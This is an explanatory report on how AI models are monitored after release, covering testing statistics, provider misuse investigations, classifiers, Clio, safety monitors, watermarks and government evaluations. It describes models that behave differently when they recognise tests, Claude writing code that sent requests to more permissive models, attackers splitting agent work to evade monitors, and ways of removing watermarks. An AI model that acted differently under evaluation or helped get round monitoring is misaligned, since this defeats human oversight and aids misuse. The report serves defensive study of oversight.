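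Providers can learn more from a test question by asking it many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused it. The highest of these probabilities grew in a regular pattern as they added questions, and they used that pattern to predict the risk from a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful for finding problems early, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and a billion uses is far beyond the range they tested.

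### Attackers and models that recognise tests

Both the 3/n rule and the forecasts assume that the test questions resemble the questions people will ask later. Attackers look for questions that the testers missed. Once they find one that works, they can reuse it, so the average failure rate in the tests is a poor guide to their chances. They can also keep trying a question that usually fails. If a forbidden request succeeds once in a thousand attempts, someone who sends it a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

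Tests can also understate the risk if the model recognises them. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every thousand real uses but never when it detects a test. Ten thousand tests that it recognises would show no failures and give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, although the true rate is 0.1%, or a million failures in a billion uses. Running more tests of the same kind would lower the bound further and make the provider more confident in an estimate that is already too low.

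The evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and concluded that the results couldn't provide reliable evidence of how well the model was aligned, because its outputs so often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Tests that look more like ordinary use would help, as would evidence from ordinary use itself, which a provider can gather only after release.

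### When the risk falls

Better defences can make a model less dangerous. A model that can exploit a software flaw can no longer do so on computers where the flaw has been patched. Stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA would make a model's advice on pathogens harder to put into practice. Defences can also get worse, for example if a bank replaces staff who check identities with a voice test that a model can fool.

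Newer models can make an older one irrelevant, because an attacker who can use a better model has little reason to choose the older one. On AISI's set of narrow hacking tasks, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time, even on the longest tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours. Most earlier models add very little to the danger posed by someone with full access to those two. This reduces an older model's share of the total risk from AI without reducing the total.

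An old model can remain relevant to risk after better ones are released. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. The better models may also be behind filters and account checks, while the older one can be downloaded without them. A criminal whom Anthropic has banned may still prefer last year's open-weight model, especially if someone has since written better software for it.

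## Monitoring by a provider that runs its own model

A provider that hosts its own model can see how people use it, but it has to find a few dangerous conversations among a huge number of harmless ones, preferably without reading everyone's messages.

### From a request to a ban

When a request arrives, the provider's software usually logs the text along with the account, the time and the internet address. Some business customers have contracts that forbid keeping the text. Classifiers score the request, and often the answer as the model writes it, for signs of prohibited use. If the score is high enough, the software can block the exchange immediately or queue it for review. Other software looks for linked accounts, such as those that share a payment card, log in through the same proxy server or send nearly identical prompts. Human investigators then read the flagged material and decide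 what to do.

Leads also come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public information among its sources. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. They ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve safeguards, and sometimes inform governments or other companies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an investigation that began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. Such work can help vaccine developers, but this project was to take place at a military research institute, so investigators looked further even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. They found a platform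 serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't sell access. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a zero-retention service to hide what its users asked. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the authorities and other affected AI companies.

The operator returned within days of the ban. Within weeks, its developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the platform's users still reached Claude through zero-retention services. The developers also changed their software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals. The research continued, although the ban delayed the operator somewhat and Anthropic learned a good deal from it.

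Banning accounts one at a time works even less well against large networks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges to three Chinese AI companies, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily match, so the pattern appears only when someone connects the accounts. Anthropic now tries to trace such traffic to an organisation and act against all its accounts together. It can also require proof of identity from accounts that seem to resell access or operate from unsupported countries.

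A provider can also mistake several people's activity for one person's. One account used to draft a grant application on poxviruses turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anyone who read the account's history as one person's work would have badly misjudged that person.

Classifiers recognise a topic much more easily than an intention. Anthropic designed its biology classifier to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. The classifier largely did not hinder two research programmes on venoms and toxins, which could have led to painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer advanced biological capabilities only to users it had verified.

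### A hundred dangerous conversations in a billion

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when it looks for something very rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 of a billion conversations are dangerous. A first classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second check, which examines only what the first has flagged, catches 90% and also has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results are:

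| After | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 95 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,500 |
| Second check | About 86 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 13 |

At ten minutes per conversation, one person would need roughly a hundred working years to review the first list. The second would take about 180 hours, which five people could finish in a week.

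Most of this improvement depends on the two checks making independent errors, which is hard to achieve. Both may be language models trained on similar examples, so both may mistake vaccine research for weapons research. If the second check repeats only a tenth of the first one's false alarms, 100,000 harmless conversations stay on the list instead of 1,000, and reviewers have to read more than a thousand conversations for each dangerous one. The number of dangerous conversations on the list wouldn't fall, and could rise to 90, because both checks tend to catch the same obvious cases.

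The second check isn't run on the five dangerous conversations that the first classifier missed. To catch those, the provider could run both checks on every conversation and investigate if either raises an alarm. If the checks are independent, this would miss only one dangerous conversation in 200, but it would raise about two million false alarms. Running both wouldn't help if an attacker writes in a cipher that neither check can decode.

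A provider therefore gains more from a second check that uses different evidence, such as the account's payment history, than from another classifier reading the same text. Similarly, *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) warns that a model trained to weed out false alarms using cases already verified as safe may reproduce the original monitor's errors unless its developers allow for how the monitor selected those cases. The paper also notes that repeated false warnings make people less willing to respond to later ones, so a reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of them may well dismiss a real one.

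### Clio and the analysis of whole populations

A classifier finds only the kinds of misuse its developers thought of. To learn what else people do with Claude, Anthropic built Clio, a system that finds patterns in millions of conversations without requiring staff to read them (*Clio*, 2024).

Clio works in stages, which *CLIOPATRA* (2026) sets out:

1. A language model describes each conversation briefly, for instance by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
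2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters with few conversations or few users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, and a model summarises each remaining cluster.
4. Another model rates how well each summary protects privacy, from 1 for names or locations to 5 for purely general details.

The last stage groups the clusters under broader headings so that staff can browse them. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

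Clio's minimum cluster size protects privacy but hides rare misuse. If one person asked ten questions about a nerve agent, the questions would probably be dropped with the small clusters or grouped into a large one about chemistry. Clio therefore helps a provider notice a coordinated campaign or a new habit among thousands of people, while classifiers are better at finding a lone attacker.

Its privacy protection also has limits. *CLIOPATRA* examines how an attacker could extract private information from such summaries. A minimum of 50 conversations protects a user only if the other 49 come from ordinary users. An attacker could write dozens of conversations resembling the target's, hoping that they will be clustered with it and that the summary will reveal private information. The model that checks the summaries may catch this, but it offers no mathematical guarantee. Google researchers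 have proposed a related system, Urania, that uses differential privacy to limit how much any one person's data can affect what staff see.

Anthropic's Economic Index uses Clio to track which work tasks people give to Claude. Anthropic also extended Clio to agents that operate a computer by introducing hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then summarises many of those summaries together. This lets reviewers spot misuse that is visible only across a series of interactions, and check the original interactions if necessary.

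### What providers have caught

Anthropic and OpenAI publish regular reports on misuse. The examples below come from Anthropic's 2026 report and three other sources. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) is about Russian propaganda. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports an OpenAI disclosure about distillation.

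| Operation | Scale | Timing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage (Anthropic) | About 30 targets and a handful of confirmed break-ins | Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and took ten days to map it | Bans during the investigation, and warnings to affected organisations |
| French-speaking hacktivist (Anthropic) | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | A month on stolen API keys in spring 2026 | Disruption and stronger safeguards |
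| Fake dating profiles (Anthropic) | More than 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 users | Two weeks of activity in April 2026 | Bans, and details passed to Apple, Google and other AI companies |
| Distillation by Alibaba (Anthropic) | Over 151 million exchanges | May to July 2026 | A ban on nearly 5,000 accounts, after which the traffic moved to others |
| "Stop News" propaganda (OpenAI) | A set of accounts aimed at Africa and the UK | Exposed in October 2024, and back by October 2025 | A second round of bans |
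| Distillation of ChatGPT (The News International) | More than 15,000 accounts | Disclosed by 1 October 2026 | Disruption of the campaign |

The time from first misuse to detection would be the most useful figure for judging a monitoring system, but it can rarely be worked out from these accounts. The hacktivist went undetected for at least a month. Extortionists linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks, partly because their requests appeared under a legitimate customer's name. Anthropic did better against several influence operations. It could see the operators planning campaigns and writing articles, and it stopped some of them before they had an audience.

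The reports cover only detected misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may also have contributed to the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample isn't representative even of the accounts Anthropic banned.

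Operations discovered by outsiders can help estimate how many a provider misses. Anthropic, for example, learned from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group about a Russian operation that placed propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic. If outsiders found 20 operations and the provider already knew of 12, its detection rate would be around 60%. This assumes that the operations outsiders find are as easy for the provider to detect as the rest, which is unlikely, but even a rough figure would be more informative than a list of operations the provider caught.

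Providers also see only part of each operation. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) states that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. Some operations do much of their work without AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did honest research without knowing that Russians ran it.

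### When each step looks harmless

A chatbot's user usually has to ask for something harmful to get it. An agent may instead carry out hundreds of smaller actions that system administrators do every day, such as listing the computers on a network, testing a password and copying a folder. Whether these actions amount to a crime depends on their order and on whether the network's owner gave permission.

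Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts they studied had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The number of attack techniques an account used was a poor indicator of how dangerous it was. The Chinese espionage group received the highest possible risk score with 30 techniques, yet dozens of medium-risk accounts had used about as many. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude choose and carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect long sequences of autonomous actions and cases where the model decides to move from one target to the next.

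Such monitoring needs a record of the whole job, including the commands the agent ran and the results it got back. Attackers can split that record across agents and sessions. Another Chinese-speaking group had a lead agent divide the work among many subagents running in parallel. The group also stored target lists and stolen passwords in files so that a later session could continue the work. A monitor that examined each subagent separately would see only a fragment of the plan.

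The dating apps show that the same problem can arise without any hacking. The instructions to Claude read like an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation showed that users were paying to talk to people who didn't exist. Investigators could recognise the fraud only by combining the conversations with information about the apps.

Agents also leave providers less time to react. In one attack, ShinyHunters went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud account in about three hours. Only automatic blocking of the kind Anthropic uses on Fable 5 could have stopped that attack, though a ten-day investigation can still prevent the next one.

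### Alarms with a known error rate

Checking an agent at every step makes a false alarm during a job more likely. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the errors are independent, a harmless job of 500 steps has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. The provider therefore needs to control the false-alarm rate for the entire job.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simple way to do this. Another model gives the conversation a safety score after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the provider takes *n* conversations that people have confirmed as harmless and counts how many, *k*, would have triggered an alarm at any point. It then chooses the highest threshold for which

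*(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε*

where *ε* is the false-alarm rate it is willing to accept. With 999 harmless conversations and a limit of 1%, it can tolerate nine false alarms among them. This keeps the expected rate for future conversations within the limit, provided they resemble the ones used to set the threshold. For a limit of one in a million, the provider would need at least 999,999 confirmed harmless conversations.

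A second approach, the sequential test, accumulates evidence as the conversation goes on. It works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets at each step that the conversation is unsafe, at odds that would be fair if it were safe. In a safe conversation, the expected stake never grows, so the stake has at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching 1,000, however often the monitor checks it. A provider that wants a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% can therefore raise the alarm when the stake reaches 1,000.

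Schirmer and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematical solutions, some with mistakes. The sequential tests caught somewhat more of the wrong answers but caught them later, and one version exceeded its guaranteed false-alarm rate at the strictest settings. The simple threshold flagged errors, on average, about halfway through the solution. On harmful content, the result depended mainly on the quality of the safety score. The threshold method caught nearly all the harmful answers when it used a classifier trained for the task. Every method caught fewer than 80% when the classifier was general-purpose and the conversations were ones in which people had tried to provoke the model.

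These experiments allowed false-alarm rates of 5% or more. On a billion conversations, 5% would mean 50 million false alarms, so the results don't show how many dangerous conversations the methods would catch at the lower rates a large provider needs. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, not missed attacks. A model update, such as OpenAI's April 2025 change to GPT-4o, can make the old threshold invalid.

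Similar methods can detect changes in the overall level of risk across all traffic. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, summarise a technique called prediction-powered risk monitoring. An AI labels a large number of conversations, people label a small sample, and the software combines the two into a lower bound on the current rate of harm. If even the lower bound exceeds the acceptable rate, the provider has good grounds to act, and the method limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in the stream. It costs much less than having people label everything. Banerjee and Raju object that such monitors detect when risk has crossed a threshold but don't identify the cause.

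### What companies commit to in writing

Many developers publish safety frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

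Most companies scored near zero on commitments to find unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and define no process for detecting new threats. This is a serious gap in monitoring after release, because a company that looks only for listed risks may miss one that its customers have just discovered. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Unless a company states this limit, outsiders cannot tell when its monitoring results should lead it to restrict or withdraw a model.

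The scores measure written promises rather than what companies do. Anthropic's use of Clio shows that a company can look for unknown problems in practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement and checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Young companies in a new field are also likely to score badly against standards from aviation. But written commitments matter because a company can quietly drop a practice it never promised to maintain when monitoring becomes expensive or reveals something embarrassing. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had already weakened without a clear explanation.

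California's SB 53 may encourage developers to write vague frameworks. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a developer that makes fewer commitments has fewer it can be fined for breaking. Requiring specific content in the framework would reduce that incentive.

### Privacy, secrecy and detection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and business plans. Once a provider stores those conversations, a thief can steal them, a court can demand them and an employee can read them. Some people will stop asking for help if they think a stranger may read the question. Everyone who uses the service bears these risks, while only a tiny share of the stored conversations will ever help investigators.

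Anthropic's investigations show how much a provider can learn about people who never chose to use its service. In 2026 it found that Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. That traffic included surveillance data on an individual in Chengdu, live passwords for a Russian government database and a Chinese company's plans for its main AI programme. Anthropic published descriptions of all three. The discovery exposed a serious deception of those customers, but it also confirmed that an American provider can read the work sent to it and disclose what it finds, as a foreign government or company might fear.

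A broad search also examines the activity of many innocent people. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It considers the search justified because a few had possible military uses. Searching this broadly seems reasonable for work on dangerous pathogens, but would be much harder to defend for political opinions or minor fraud.

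Political cases raise a further difficulty because the provider may have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned in 2026. One group produced comments claiming that AI data centres raised families' electricity bills. OpenAI had good reason to ban accounts in a covert foreign campaign, but it also depends on data centres, and many Americans sincerely hold the opinion those accounts promoted. An independent reviewer with access to the evidence could confirm that OpenAI acted because of the deception rather than the opinion.

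Deleting logs quickly protects users but makes slow campaigns harder to reconstruct. Anthropic keeps traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, which would barely cover the hacktivist's month of activity, and a patient attacker could take longer. Keeping everything for a year would help investigators but put much more private text at risk. A sensible compromise is to keep most conversations briefly, keep flagged ones longer, and analyze the rest in aggregate. Providers should also record which employees open a conversation and why. The case for keeping text and verifying users is much stronger for models that could help with a biological weapon than for a model that mainly writes emails.

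Providers can legitimately keep some details of their monitoring secret, because an attacker who knew the exact threshold for flagging an account could stay just below it. That doesn't justify secrecy about how well the monitoring works. A provider could publish how many accounts it banned, how many bans it reversed on appeal and how long the misuse had lasted before detection. Attackers would learn little from these figures, and customers could judge whether the monitoring was useful enough to justify their loss of privacy.

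## Monitoring a model without the provider's logs

Regulators, researchers and journalists can't read a provider's logs, and the publisher of an open-weight model has none, because users' prompts never reach it. All of them depend on what they can observe from outside. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides information about a released model into three kinds.

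| Information | What it covers | Who has it for a hosted model | Who has it for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage | Which companies and industries build on the model, and how heavily | The provider and any cloud host | Cloud hosts, for the copies they run |
| Application usage | What people do with a finished product | The company that sells the product, and often the host | The same companies, or only the user of a private copy |
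| Impacts and incidents | Effects on people, including accidents and near misses | Victims, police, hospitals, regulators | The same people |

A bank knows when a thief has emptied its customers' accounts, whether the thief used a hosted model or a downloaded one. It is much harder to find out which model the thief used, or whether wider use of AI has made such thefts more common. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to link the three kinds of information. They compare this with drug safety, where the US Food and Drug Administration combines doctors' individual reports with data on whole populations.

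Outsiders have some substitutes for a provider's logs, such as business surveys, estimates of web traffic and conversations that users volunteer. WildChat collected about a million conversations by offering free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. Such a collection is good evidence of ordinary use, but someone planning a crime is unlikely to contribute to it.

### Finding derivatives on download sites

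Uploaders can leave out the label that names the model theirs was derived from, but an investigator can compare the two models' weights. Training starts from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models are unrelated. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an altered copy stays recognisably close to its original.

Someone can hide the copying by reordering the units inside each layer, along with their connections. The model's answers stay the same, but a position-by-position comparison no longer works. The basic test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open models. A second version first matches units that behave alike, so it still works after reordering, and even after individual layers are retrained.

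Both tests need the weights of both models, so they don't work on a copy kept on a private computer or behind a company's API. They also miss distillation, because a student model trained from scratch on another model's answers has unrelated weights. A family tree doesn't show which derivatives are dangerous, so an investigator has to run each one or rely on its description, as 10a Labs largely did when it searched for models without refusals.

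### Traces in malware, on forums and on open servers

Attackers sometimes leave a model's name in their software. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described LAMEHUG, malware that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands to run on a victim's computer. It sent its prompts to a copy of the model hosted through Hugging Face, so a company could have cut off its access. A month later the security firm ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

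A more serious case followed in South Korea, where several of the largest banks and other financial institutions suffered break-ins in late September and early October 2026. A joint report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The model's name alone doesn't show whether the attacker ran downloaded weights or used a hosted copy, for which someone might have logs.

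Such discoveries prove that a particular use happened but don't show how common it is. They also over-represent careless attackers, because a more careful criminal can have a model write the malware in advance and then distribute code that contains no trace of the model.

Forums show what people share, sell and boast about. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted in one month of 2023 on a single dark-web forum for child sexual abuse material. Sellers' claims about their products are less reliable. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two services sold as "WormGPT", a supposed criminal chatbot, and found that one ran on xAI's hosted Grok and the other on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral.

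Investigators can also scan the internet for computers that run models and accept requests from anyone. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 such machines running Ollama in 130 countries. Such a scan can list the installed models by name, but the owner can rename a model or hide the machine behind a firewall.

### What hosts and downstream companies could report

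A cloud company that runs an open-weight model can count requests even if it keeps no prompts. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask these companies how much the models are used in each industry and region, and ask application developers what people use their products for. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and that arrangement could serve as a template.

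Voluntary reports are biased, since the companies most willing to help may have the least to hide. Companies may also refuse to report because the figures would show competitors which markets are promising. Full confidentiality would ease that worry, but Stein and colleagues warn that in other industries it has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

The House committees' investigation shows how slow it can be to track model use without regular reporting. Over seven months, the committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and consulted federal agencies and security executives. They concluded that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, a company can adapt and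 rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A hosting company may not know which model a customer has uploaded. No one has measured what share of use hosts could report, and they cannot report use on people's own computers.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues set out a widely cited design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to label a random share of the vocabulary, γ, as "green". It then makes green tokens somewhat more likely. Someone with the key can count the green tokens, g, in a text of T tokens and calculate

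*z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))*

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a text's count of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens will have about 100 green ones. A text with 140 has a z-score of 5.7, which fewer than one unmarked text in 100 million would reach. If paraphrasing removes half of that excess, the count drops to about 120, and around three in a thousand unmarked texts score that high by chance. A platform that set its threshold at 120 would wrongly flag about three million of every billion unmarked posts.

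The provider of a hosted model adds the watermark as the model generates output, but users who download a model's weights run that step themselves and can skip it. Users of the open image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, could disable its watermark by deleting a single line of code.

Researchers have tried to build the pattern into the model's weights instead. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark for image models that identified an image's source with over 90% accuracy even after the image was cropped to a tenth of its area, with fewer than one false alarm in a million. A year later, other researchers removed it by fine-tuning the model. Text models have the same weakness. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu, Li and colleagues found that a model could learn to produce watermarked text without special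 software, but that fine-tuning it on ordinary text removed the watermark.

A fingerprint identifies a copy of the model rather than its output. The publisher trains the model to give an odd answer to a secret question, then asks that question of any service it suspects of running a copy. The test works through an API, without access to the weights. Fingerprints can also arise by accident. In 2024 the Chinese developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 showed that Llama3-V, released by a team that included Stanford students, could read ancient characters from bamboo strips that the Chinese team had scanned but never published. The Llama3-V team withdrew its model. A more careful copier could filter out strange answers or merge the model with another to try to remove the trained response.

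A watermark or fingerprint can be strong evidence when it is present, but its absence shows almost nothing. These marks are more likely to help identify a company that breaks a licence than a criminal who expects someone to check for them.

### Government tests of released models

Governments can download an open-weight model and test it without asking permission. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 in September 2025, comparing them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. In simulations, such agents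 sent phishing emails and ran malware.

The jailbreaking result can help a company choose a model for its product, but it matters less for an attacker, who can retrain an open model to stop refusing. Planted instructions endanger honest users, so the models' owners would want to know what the test found about this risk. CAISI published its results with a statement from the commerce secretary that American AI "dominates", which is a reason to look closely at the choice of comparisons.

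The next evaluation was more careful on this point. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI (2026) committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. It ran the model on its own rented chips and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, to rule out errors in the setup. The nine benchmarks covered hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and two of them were not public. CAISI then placed all models on one scale with a method from educational testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability *p* that a model of ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ is

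*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

On CAISI's published version of this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance. CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind the frontier, whereas the tests DeepSeek chose suggested about two. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding its political sponsors probably did not welcome.

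The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a shorter lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks and also tested them on simulated company networks. On the tasks, DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again. A full run on the network cost about $85 with the comparable Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

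Testing a model is most useful before its weights are released. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that the model could attack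 small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it access to their networks.

Moonshot could still have changed its plans in those four days. By December, Moonshot's next open model equalled Anthropic's restricted model from June on three new, better defended networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

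Repeated tests of an open model have one advantage over tests of a hosted one, because the downloaded file never changes. Hosted models can be updated without being renamed. AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview under the same name, and in three of ten attempts the newer version completed a simulated network that no model had completed before.

### ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

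Outside testers of a restricted model need its provider's cooperation. On 10 September 2026, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He said ENISA had earlier received access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Cornelißen reports that ENISA was testing both companies' models, but Regnier confirmed testing only for Mythos 5.

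Abdullahi (2026) notes in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* that the agreement took months to negotiate and didn't cover Anthropic's newest model. ENISA doesn't appear to have published any results, so the public can't tell what ENISA tested or whether Anthropic had switched off the filters.

Britain has published more. In early December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network called "Zero Energy" without human help, according to Enikos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) reports that this took five hours. A company can use a result like that, but not a statement that testing is under way, to decide how urgently to patch its systems.

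### What independent researchers need

Government institutes test for a few severe dangers, and independent researchers find many of the other faults. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it output text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and published in November, after the 90 days that security researchers usually give companies to fix a flaw.

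That research needed only an ordinary account, but a researcher studying filters or dangerous capabilities may need a version with fewer safeguards, and may need to be told when the provider changes the model. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to give some outside evaluators access. If the weights are open, a researcher can keep the exact version and examine it for years.

Legal protection matters to researchers because testing a safeguard can look just like an attack. A provider may ban their accounts or sue them for breaching its terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. US copyright law adds a risk because it restricts bypassing technical locks. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt this kind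 of AI research.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a model needs somewhere to report it. One jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so telling only one provider leaves the others exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body that passes each report to every developer affected. For an open-weight model, that body would also have to notify the main hosts and repackagers, since many users never visit the publisher's page.

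A channel for reporting flaws is of little use if nobody has to answer the reports. But a duty to investigate every report would be too heavy. The free-software project curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless ones, many written by AI. A reasonable duty would be for the company to acknowledge a credible report within days and say by a fixed date what it will do and why. Requiring a fix would go too far, because some flaws have no known fix and the publisher of an open-weight model can't install one on other people's copies.

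### What incident databases can and cannot show

Several civil-society groups collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. The best known is the AI Incident Database. Stein and colleagues say such databases have helped researchers classify and quantify harms. A hospital considering a new AI tool can look up how similar tools have failed elsewhere.

The databases can't show how often such failures happen. A hundred reports might come from a thousand uses or a billion, and the number of reports can rise just because newspapers have become more interested. Many entries don't identify the underlying model, which makes it hard to compare open-weight models with hosted ones. Frauds that victims never notice don't appear, and near misses rarely do. Bengio and colleagues write that AI-enabled scams and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common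 and serious they are remains limited.

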